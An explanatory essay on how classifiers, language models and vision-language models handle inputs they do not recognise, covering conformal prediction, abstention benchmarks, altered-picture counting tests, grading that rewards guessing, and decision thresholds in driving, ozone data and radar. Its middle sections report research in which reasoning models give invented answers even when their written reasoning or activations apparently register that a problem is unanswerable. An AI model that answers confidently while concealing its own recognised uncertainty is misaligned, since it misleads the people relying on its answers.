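
Suppose nine calibration pictures have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.70. The classifier gives a new picture 60% for cat, 35% for truck and 5% for airplane, so these labels have scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.95. Two calibration scores are at least 0.40, one is at least 0.65 and none is at least 0.95. The p-values are therefore 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The set is {cat, truck} with α = 0.1 and {cat} with α = 0.2.

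The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new picture, paired with its true label, is then equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. At α = 0.1, the set omits the true label only if the picture is the most unusual of the ten, which has a 10% chance.

A guarantee that a system's set of labels will include the true one 90% of the time is an average over all inputs. The system could include the true label 95% of the time for common classes, which make up 90% of inputs, but only 45% of the time for rare ones, and still reach 90% overall. According to *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), no method can guarantee 90% for every input without stronger assumptions or unlimited data.

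If the true label is not on the system's list, the prediction set cannot contain it. The dog that was given 97.6% for "cat" has a score of 0.024 for that label and a p-value of 0.8, while the other two labels have p-values of 0.1. At α = 0.1 the set is {cat}, the same as for an ordinary cat. Xie and colleagues prove that if a share u of inputs have labels absent from the data, the set contains the true label at most 1 − u of the time. In one of their examples, half of the new inputs have unseen labels, so the nominal coverage of 90% falls to at most 50%.

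Their remedy is a "joker", an extra label that stands for every class not yet seen. The system adds it to the set unless there is enough evidence that the input belongs to a class already seen. The simplest test counts M₁, the number of labels that occur exactly once among the n examples:

p-value of "new label" = (M₁ + 1) / (n + 1)

When many labels have been seen only once, this suggests that many others remain unseen. If 49 people appear only once among 999 labelled photographs, the p-value is 0.05; if 199 do, it is 0.2. The system leaves out the joker if the p-value is no higher than the error allotted to this test. A second version also uses the features of the input, so the system can leave out the joker more often when the input looks like a frequently seen class.

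Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, using between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled pictures and a coverage target of 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target when it had few labelled pictures, because many people in the test did not appear in them. With the joker, the prediction sets met the target throughout.

The guarantee requires that new classes come from the same source as the labelled data, as with new faces in the same collection. A classifier with thousands of pictures each of cats, airplanes and trucks has no label that occurs only once. Its p-value for a new label is therefore 1/(n + 1), close to zero, and it will almost never add the joker. If dogs arrive only after training, the guarantee does not cover them. The joker does not identify the new class, and it can appear beside known labels. The method may return larger sets than necessary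 because it divides the allowed error among several tests. Xie and colleagues used the data to choose this division. Their proof does not cover that choice, although the sets still met the target in their experiments.

### Diseases absent from training

Abstention suits medical classifiers because a doctor can examine the cases the system declines. According to *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, studies of retinal scan classifiers generally report accuracies of 85% to 99%. Most of these studies use very large training sets, skip testing on a second dataset, or take all their scans from one manufacturer's device. The reported accuracies do not measure how a classifier handles a patient whose disease is outside the label set.

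*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* tested a model that classifies skin lesions as melanoma or benign on pictures of actinic keratosis and seborrheic keratosis, two conditions absent from its training data. The model labelled them with about the same confidence as it labelled melanomas. Suppose a clinic sets a confidence threshold that lets the model answer on 90% of melanomas, and 50 patients have one of these two conditions. The model would label about 45 of them, and a confident "benign" could falsely reassure some of them.

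The researchers also trained a model with the gambler's loss, which gives the network an explicit option to abstain, but this did not improve its choice of which pictures to answer. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* suggests an "other" class of varied examples as one remedy. This class would have the same limits as the "unknown" class described earlier.

*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* warns that a network's uncertainty may not be suited to finding unfamiliar images.

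Some tests of medical AI now include conditions that were absent from the training data. One is the ISIC 2019 skin lesion challenge, which *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* describes and whose test set had one such class. *PEOS-Net*, a study of tomato diseases, also tested on unknown classes, but it held out only two diseases, both from the same photo collection as the known ones. The study acknowledges that its results may be specific to those two diseases and may not carry over to pictures taken in the field.

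### Who bears the cost of abstention

Abstention can improve average accuracy while making the system worse for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube or other device, whose condition may still be undiagnosed.

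On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more. For the group with the lowest initial accuracy, the results were less favourable:

- On photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour, its accuracy fell.
- On the X-rays, online comments and photographs of birds, its accuracy rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of all inputs. The accuracy of the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

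Withholding low-confidence answers can lower a model's accuracy on a group if the model is more confident when it is wrong about that group than when it is right. Suppose it labels 60 of 100 patients in the group correctly. If a confidence threshold withholds 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, 20 correct and 30 wrong answers remain, and accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a reference that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them at random across groups. The models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. When the researchers instead trained models to have similar accuracy on every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires a group label for each example, which developers often lack.

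*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method for adjusting a trained classifier to meet limits on both disparities and abstention. The method needs only unlabelled examples. With enough of them, it can meet these limits regardless of the original classifier's quality, but its accuracy still depends on that classifier.

Novelty scores could add another disparity. Members of groups that are rare in the training data may score as more novel, so the system may decline to answer for them more often, even when its labels would be right. Narasimhan and colleagues leave the effect of their method on rare groups for future work.

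Abstention also creates work for whoever handles the declined cases. A clinic that processes 1,000 images a day at 80% coverage sends 200 to its doctors. If they can review only 50, unreviewed images will accumulate, even if the threshold looks best for accuracy. Narasimhan and colleagues account for such a limit by capping the share of inputs the system may reject. But if 100 of the 1,000 images show unknown conditions and the cap is 50 images, the system must label at least 50 of those 100, however good its novelty score is.

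A developer can also include the workload in c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of abstaining varies between inputs. Suppose c is 0.2 for a review when doctors are free and 0.5 when they are busy. The threshold then falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when doctors are busy, and the system answers the input with a 57% chance of a correct label instead of declining it. Answering has the lower expected cost, but the patient now has a 43% chance of a wrong label because the clinic is short of staff.

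## Do language and vision-language models say when they do not recognise something?

A classifier of cats, airplanes and trucks has to give a picture of a dog one of those three labels unless its developers add a rule that lets it decline. A language model needs no such rule, because it writes one word or piece of a word at a time and so can produce any answer, including "I don't know". Its knowledge is still limited, because many facts appear rarely or never in its training text.

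In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The question looks ordinary because the model's training data contains thousands like it, so a score that measures how unfamiliar an input looks would probably not flag it. Asking several times and comparing the answers can help, much as disagreement within an ensemble does, but not if the model repeats the same wrong date.

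It is also hard to tell what is out-of-distribution for such a model, because developers publish little about their training data and outsiders usually can't tell whether it contained a given question. The novelty scores built on CLIP avoid this problem by comparing a picture with a typed list of classes, but an ordinary question comes without a list. Researchers therefore mostly test behaviour by asking a model questions it should not answer, or showing it pictures that contradict what it has learned, and counting how often its response flags the problem.

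### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made the other three from well-known mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question, which removes the information needed to answer it. The questions call for abstention for six reasons:

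- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
- The background omits a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog whose medicine is dosed by the kilogram.
- It is unclear what the user wants to know.

Only the third reason concerns a gap in the model's own knowledge. The others would also prevent a well-informed person from answering, so the benchmark mainly measures whether a model detects a fault in the question.

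Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. Abstentions included admissions of uncertainty and partial answers as well as plain refusals, and the judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a checked sample. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference.

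Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers usually train them by rewarding correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, including on mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. When s1.1 was allowed to reason at greater length, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

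A separate comparison tested the Tülu 3 models at successive stages of training. Rewarding answers that a program could check made the models abstain less, which fits the result for reasoning models. But on questions with missing background, abstention fell most at an earlier stage, when the models learned to imitate example responses. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that few of those examples included questions with missing information.

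The judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain these differences. If it errs equally often in both directions, its errors make models look more alike than they are. A larger limitation is that newer models have since replaced some of those tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that both kinds of model abstained more often when a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's question) described when to abstain. The prompt caused few unnecessary refusals. They doubt that it improves reasoning about uncertainty, but a developer can add it without retraining the model.

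### Problems that reasoning models answer anyway

The doubts in the written reasoning raise the possibility that these models detect the fault and answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models for this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, using mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition. One problem is to find the value of (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), with ⊗ left undefined. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to write "I don't know" if information was missing.

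The models abstained on between 16.9% (the weakest model) and 54.2% (Qwen3-14B) of the unsolvable problems. When they failed, they either invented the missing fact, such as a shipping charge of $9.99 that the problem never mentioned, or kept restarting their reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the second case, they had often already written that the problem lacked information.

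Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at intermediate points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept going over the same reasoning, it answered "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and most explanations were correct. These explanations are weaker evidence, because the request reveals that the problem is unanswerable.

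More direct evidence came from probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Liu and colleagues trained them on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes could distinguish the two with more than 80% accuracy. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to decide anything. The probes might also have picked up on awkward wording introduced when the problems were edited. They therefore don't establish that the models "err knowingly".

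Liu and colleagues monitored models' activations during reasoning and steered the models towards abstaining when the activations indicated an unsolvable problem. Abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by one to three percentage points in four of the five models and rose slightly in the other. The method requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell their models only as a service do not normally give.

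### Familiar things with a part added or removed

A picture can also contradict what a model has learned. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of well-known things. They gave dogs and other mammals a fifth leg, birds a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and changed flags, chessboards, other game boards and optical illusions. They also drew grids of dice and tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

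All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures. They averaged 17.05% on altered ones, and 2.12% on animal legs. The overall average includes optical illusions, where the models chose between two answers and scored about 51%. They averaged 11.4% on the other six subjects. About 76% of all answers would have been right for the familiar version, much as Bruner and Postman's students saw a red six of spades and reported an ordinary card.

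Several findings suggest that the models had the visual information but did not use it. A simple classifier trained on features from the vision part of such models counted the legs with 95% accuracy. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, while telling the models to double-check their answers hardly helped. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some questions, but accuracy fell again beyond a certain length.

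However, some of the altered parts were thin or small, and people under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96% on the same test. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this difficulty by using 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, mostly with small numbers of clearly visible parts. People who saw each picture for only a few seconds chose the right number for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones, while sixteen models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. The usual number accounted for 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures, which would be surprising if they were simply bad at counting.

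High accuracy on ordinary pictures does not rule out this weakness. Sonnet 5 had the best score on those, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones, behind the smaller open model Gemma-4-31B with 64.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning for this comparison. Switching it on in four models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 percentage points on average. Warning all sixteen models that some pictures had been altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, added 4.3 points.

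The errors seem to come mainly from recognising the object. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, while blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. But Vo and colleagues also found that adding a brand or other name to the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, so words can strengthen the effect.

### Missing options and absent objects

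Researchers can test this by removing the right option from a multiple-choice question and checking whether the model rejects all the others. Like the three-class classifier shown a dog, the language model then has no correct option to choose, but it can still write "none of these". Kirichenko and colleagues list such questions among the existing tests of abstention.

The results are easiest to interpret when the same questions are also asked with the right option included, because this shows whether a model fails to reject wrong options even on questions it can answer. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 ordinary questions correctly. With the right option removed, it rejects all the remaining options on 30 questions and picks one on the other 70. Even if all 30 rejections were among the 80 questions it had answered correctly, it chose a wrong option on the other 50.

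The equivalent test for pictures is to ask about an object that is not there. Vo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ye-Bin and colleagues (2024) deleted objects from scenes where they commonly appear, then asked models whether each object was present. The models often answered yes. They seem to answer based on what such a scene usually contains, just as they answer that an animal has four legs once they recognise it as a dog.

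Vision-language models tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions whatever the picture shows. Vo and colleagues also asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", where the right answer was always "yes" for the original pictures and "no" for the altered ones. The models scored 100% on the originals and 25% on the altered pictures. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and 0%, so these scores alone cannot distinguish a bias towards familiar animals from a bias towards agreeing. The counting questions do not have this problem.

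Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions for this reason, and their pictures with missing parts come close to an absent-object test. When they removed a part, such as one of four legs, the models still gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time. When they added parts, the models gave the usual number only 22% to 36% of the time. An extra part gives a vision system something to detect, but a missing part leaves only ordinary background, so nothing in the picture counts against the usual number.

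### Why some wrong answers are built in by training

Kalai and colleagues explain false answers in two steps, one for each main stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Their theorem shows that a model that does this well will produce some false statements even if the text contains none. It relates writing true statements to the task of classifying statements as valid or false:

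error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

Here E is the number of plausible false statements and V is the number of valid ones. The term δ measures miscalibration. The model assigns some text a probability above 1/E, and δ is the difference between that text's share of the model's own output and its share of real text.

The proof turns the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The test mixes equal amounts of real statements and randomly chosen false ones, so each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of it. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice what the mistake adds to the misclassification rate. The classifier can also reject real statements. If these make up a share m of real text and δ is zero, then statements with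 a probability of at most 1/E also make up a share m of the model's output. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of the output within that share, and the rest of the share is false.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. If δ is zero and the classifier gets 20% of the test wrong, at least 39.5% of the model's answers are false.

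Birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn, so a model can know only the ones it has read. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. As with the "joker" in conformal prediction, the number of facts seen once indicates how many remain unseen. The full formula subtracts other terms from this share, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the minimum error rate is therefore about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave a similar bound, but did not allow for questions or for "I don't know" as an answer.

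These results do not make false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions these cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would avoid errors because it would not imitate the whole range of human text.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The later stages of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit.

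Their remedy is to state a confidence level t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t, except that the grader announces the cost in advance.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A replies "I don't know" to the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 10 of them right.

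| Confidence level t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

Usual grading ranks Model B first even though it gave 30 wrong answers. The order reverses once t exceeds 0.25, the share of B's guesses that were right. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

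The mathematics of this argument is simple and hard to dispute, but it is less certain that grading is the main reason models keep guessing. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nobody in these studies trained the same model under both kinds of grading and compared the results. The Tülu comparison gives indirect support, since rewards for checkable answers reduced abstention, but abstention also fell at a stage that used no such rewards.

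Other parts of training may also reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to reward models, which are trained on people's preferences between responses and then used to train language models. People often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one, so changing the benchmarks would not remove this pressure to guess.

A penalty also works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a test in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after later training. A model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer will still give it when t is 0.9. The five-legged dog may be such a case. If the model simply reads the picture as an ordinary dog, it has no reason to treat "four" as a guess. An explicit warning had only a small effect in *CounterCount*, which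 suggests that better instructions would not be enough. The argument about grading applies best where a model already has some sign of its uncertainty, as the reasoning models did with unsolvable problems.

### Scores from late 2025 to late 2026

One independent test already deducts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) contains difficult factual questions from many fields, and its index is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero on the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it.

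By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with a score of 33, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. In September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's release, Artificial Analysis scored that model at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

The published accuracy and index allow a rough estimate of how often two of these models declined to answer, assuming that a wrong answer lowers the index as much as a right one raises it.

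| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

The newer model's index is 23 points higher, partly because it answered more questions correctly and partly because it declined to answer more of the rest. It still gave wrong answers to almost three quarters of the questions it did not answer correctly.

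A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declined nearly every question it could not answer correctly. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The index avoids this problem because declining a question earns no points.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. It warns that most models therefore score lower on the new version, so these scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. Across 86 models, scores on published and unpublished questions differed by 0.2 points on average, which suggests that the published questions had not given models an unfair advantage.

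Scores on altered pictures have also risen, but unevenly. *Seed2.0*, developer ByteDance's own comparison from early 2026, gives results on the benchmark by Vo and colleagues and on CountBench, an ordinary counting test.

| Model | Altered pictures | CountBench |
|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | 90.3 |

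All four models could count ordinary objects, so the differences on altered pictures must come largely from something other than counting ability. ByteDance was comparing its own model with its competitors' models, and developers can train on similar pictures once a benchmark is published. Seed2.0 Pro's score of 77.4 may therefore overstate how well it would handle a kind of alteration that the benchmark does not include. *CounterCount*, which uses different pictures and newer models, still found that GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 scored below the best open models and far below people.

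## Should an unclassified detection be treated as real or as absent?

A system that detects something it cannot classify must still decide how to respond. If a car's lidar registers a small cluster of points on the road that fits no known class, leaving the cluster unlabeled does not determine whether the car should brake or drive on.

### Presence and kind

The probability that a detection is a bicycle, for example, is the product of two others:

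P(bicycle) = P(something is there) × P(bicycle, given that something is there)

Suppose the cluster has a 60% chance of coming from a real object. If it does, the object has a 50% chance of being a vehicle, 30% a pedestrian, 10% a bicycle and 10% something outside the known classes. The classifier identifies 90% of objects in known classes and none of the others, so it fails to identify 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 19% of real objects. Suppose it also fails to identify this cluster.

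This failure changes the probabilities of the kinds. Given a real object, the chance that it belongs to no known class rises from 10% to 0.1/0.19, or 53%, and the chance of a vehicle falls from 50% to 26%. The effect on presence depends on how often false detections, such as returns from spray, also go unnamed:

odds of a real object after = odds before × P(no name | real) / P(no name | false)

If false detections also go unnamed 19% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the chance of a real object stays at 60%. If 95% of them go unnamed, the ratio is 0.2, so the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.3 and the chance of a real object falls to 23%.

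Developers can measure both rates on recordings in which people have marked every real object. The answer will vary between detectors. The vision-language detectors that Miller and colleagues tested gave familiar names to huge numbers of false detections, so for those detectors a missing name would be weak evidence that no object is present. A system that treats every unnamed detection as absent assigns zero probability to its being real, which would be correct only if the detector always named the real objects it detected.

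### The threshold for acting

Suppose a false alarm (braking when nothing is there) costs F and a miss (driving on when something is there) costs M, while correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that the detection is real, braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and driving on has one of p × M. Braking is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

Let M be 1,000. On an empty road, sudden braking only jolts the passengers, so F might be 1. The car should then brake if p exceeds 1/1,001, or 0.1%. With another car close behind, F might be 50, which raises the threshold to 50/1,050, or 4.8%. The probability for the cluster of points exceeds both thresholds, whether it is 60% or 23%. Waiting to brake until an object is more likely than not to be there would make sense only if a miss were no worse than a false alarm.

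Low thresholds produce many false alarms. If every detection had exactly a 0.1% chance of being real, 999 of every 1,000 stops would be unnecessary, but braking would still be no worse on average than driving on. A high share of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that a policy is wrong.

M includes only the harm that acting would prevent. If the object is so close that braking would avoid half the harm, M falls to 500, and the threshold with a car behind rises to 50/550, or 9.1%.

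Some real objects are harmless, and braking for a plastic bag does about as much harm as braking for nothing, so p should be the probability that something harmful is there. If the cluster has a 60% chance of being real and 5% of such objects are harmful, p is 3%, which is enough to justify braking on the empty road but not with another car behind. The car therefore needs only to distinguish harmful objects from harmless ones, which it may be able to do from size and movement without identifying them.

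### The value of looking again

The car can also slow down gently and take more measurements before it decides. Suppose this costs 2, and the new measurements report an object 95% of the time when one is there and 10% of the time when none is. If the car then brakes only when they report an object, the expected cost with another car behind is

2 + p × 0.05 × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 0.10 × 50

| Probability of a harmful object | Drive on | Brake at once | Slow down and look again |
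|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 49.8 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 9.3 |
| 23% | 230 | 38.5 | 17.4 |
| 60% | 600 | 20 | 34 |

Looking again has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.7% and 45%. Below that range, the chance of an object is too small to justify slowing down. Above it, the new measurements are unlikely to change the decision. At 60%, even if they show no object, the chance of one is still 7.7%, so the car should brake anyway. On the empty road, the loss from braking at once is never more than 1, so it makes no sense to accept a loss of 2 for more information.

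Braking at once can become the better choice if looking again takes too long. If a fifth of the harm becomes unavoidable during the delay, the expected loss from looking again at a 23% probability rises from 17.4 to 61.1, which is higher than the expected loss from braking at once. Uber's one-second check in Tempe began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car did not brake during it, which left only 0.2 seconds to brake.

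More measurements also help less if they repeat the errors of the first. Spray that produced one false return may well produce another.

### Low ozone readings over Antarctica

Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, correct the popular story that NASA's software deleted very low satellite readings over Antarctica and that nobody at NASA noticed them until British scientists published their own measurements in May 1985. Both are NASA scientists, and Bhartia helped present the first satellite map of the ozone hole.

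The software estimated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Their totals ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of the ozone above a place. It could not reliably process readings far outside this range, so it flagged them as suspect. Processing ran about nine months late, so the readings from October 1983 did not come out until June 1984, and the team noticed the problem within hours.

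The scientists first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but quickly ruled that out. They then checked the South Pole station, which they had long trusted, and found that it reported about twice as much ozone as the satellite. The station's figure was about 300 Dobson units, a normal value (RealClimate 2017). Those readings were wrong, probably because of an operator's error. When the station's readings for October 1984 confirmed the satellite's, the team wrote up the results and submitted them to a conference that December, five months before the British paper appeared.

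The team had some reason to doubt the result, since scientists expected total ozone to decline by only about 1% per decade. An earlier satellite had also occasionally recorded very low values over Antarctica, and nobody knew whether those were errors. Because the result seemed so unlikely beforehand, conflicting readings from one trusted station were enough to delay it for months. The check went wrong because the instrument used for it was less accurate than the one being checked.

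Flagging kept the readings out of the normal results, so the software treated values it had no profile for as probably false. But the team could still recover the readings by extending the standard profiles below 200 units. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team's work, and RealClimate relies partly on their statements. The date of the conference submission is easier to check than their recollections, and it contradicts the claim that NASA found the low values only after the British paper.

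### Slow objects on air-defence radar

In February 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States. Until then, the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) had filtered many slow objects out of its radar data. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, explained in a briefing that operators set "velocity gates" to remove slow clutter (reproduced in Erickson, 2023, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*). According to FlightGlobal, other filters use size and altitude, and all of them are meant to stop wildlife and clouds from triggering alerts. A balloon drifts at the speed of the wind, so a speed filter can remove it too.

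NORAD had failed to detect four earlier Chinese balloons, which US intelligence agencies identified afterwards by other means. *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command and United States* (Erickson, 2023) also reproduces another briefing, in which VanHerck acknowledged this failure but did not blame the filters. The evidence that the filters were to blame comes from a later interview at NORAD's headquarters, in which a speaker told NBC News that the radars could see such a balloon, "but we were filtering out that data". VanHerck said that NORAD knew about the 2023 balloon as it approached Alaska and judged that it posed no physical threat, so the filters did not make NORAD miss that one altogether.

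NORAD then changed the filters to show smaller and slower objects, and within days it detected three more. A Canadian general said the change probably made these detections possible (openparliament.ca). President Biden also said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky, only of more detections (*Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response to Recent Aerial*, 2023). VanHerck said operators were also more alert after the balloon, so the filters may not explain the whole increase.

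### Three objects shot down

US fighters shot down the three objects on 10, 11 and 12 February, off Alaska, over the Yukon and over Lake Huron. NORAD looked again before it acted. It found the Alaskan object on ground radar, then sent aircraft to inspect it, according to a Pentagon briefing. On 11 February, fighters could not find another radar contact near the Canadian border before dark, and the radar operators lost it too. Hours later, a contact appeared farther east, and VanHerck thought it was probably the same object. Fighters found it the next day and shot it down over Lake Huron.

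By then there was little doubt that the objects were real, but the pilots still could not identify them. The objects were small and drifted at about wind speed, and the jets flew past them much faster. VanHerck judged that none was a military threat, but the government was also concerned that they might endanger civilian aircraft and might be watching sensitive sites.

Four days after the last shooting, Biden said that the objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Physical evidence is scarce. RCMP's *Yukon search for debris suspended* (2023) says that Canadian police ended their search without finding the second object. Task & Purpose describes an unconfirmed report that it may have been a hobby club's balloon. CTV News' *Police in Canada collected wreckage after object shot down over Lake Huron* reports that police found a weather equipment seller's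 module on the lake's shore, but one senior officer was unsure whether it came from the third object. A Canadian air force document suggested that the third object was also a balloon, used for weather monitoring, according to TWZ's *Details About Search For Mystery Object Shot Down Over Lake Huron Disclosed*.

The objects were real, so any mistake was in judging how much they mattered. They were probably harmless, but shooting them down may still have been justified, because even a small chance of a collision with an airliner can justify a costly response. The stronger criticism is that shooting an object down ends any chance to keep watching it, and here it also left little wreckage to identify. By contrast, the military had followed the large Chinese balloon across the country, studied its equipment and protected the sites along its path before shooting it down over the sea. It could wait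 partly because intelligence had already identified the balloon and the balloon flew too high to endanger airliners. After the three shootings, Biden asked for sharper rules to separate objects that probably pose a risk from those that do not.

### Cars that brake for nothing

Drivers call sudden slowing with no visible cause "phantom braking." NHTSA began investigating it in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y in February 2022, when it had counted 354 complaints (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2022). When the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026, it had counted about 25,900 incidents, most of them reported to Tesla, among 695,000 cars (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026).

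The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, while cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance feature was on. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the system. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this did not rule out a defect.

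The record does not show what the cars had detected. They may have classified a shadow as a known type of object, so these incidents are not clear examples of treating an unclassified detection as real. They are more useful as evidence about the harm from false alarms. If each reported incident had independently had at least a 1 in 8,600 chance of ending in a collision, the chance of seeing no collisions among 25,900 incidents would have been at most 5%. But attentive drivers could override the slowdowns, which were also much gentler than emergency stops. The incidents therefore suggest that slowing down and looking again does little harm, but they provide little evidence about the harm from braking hard.

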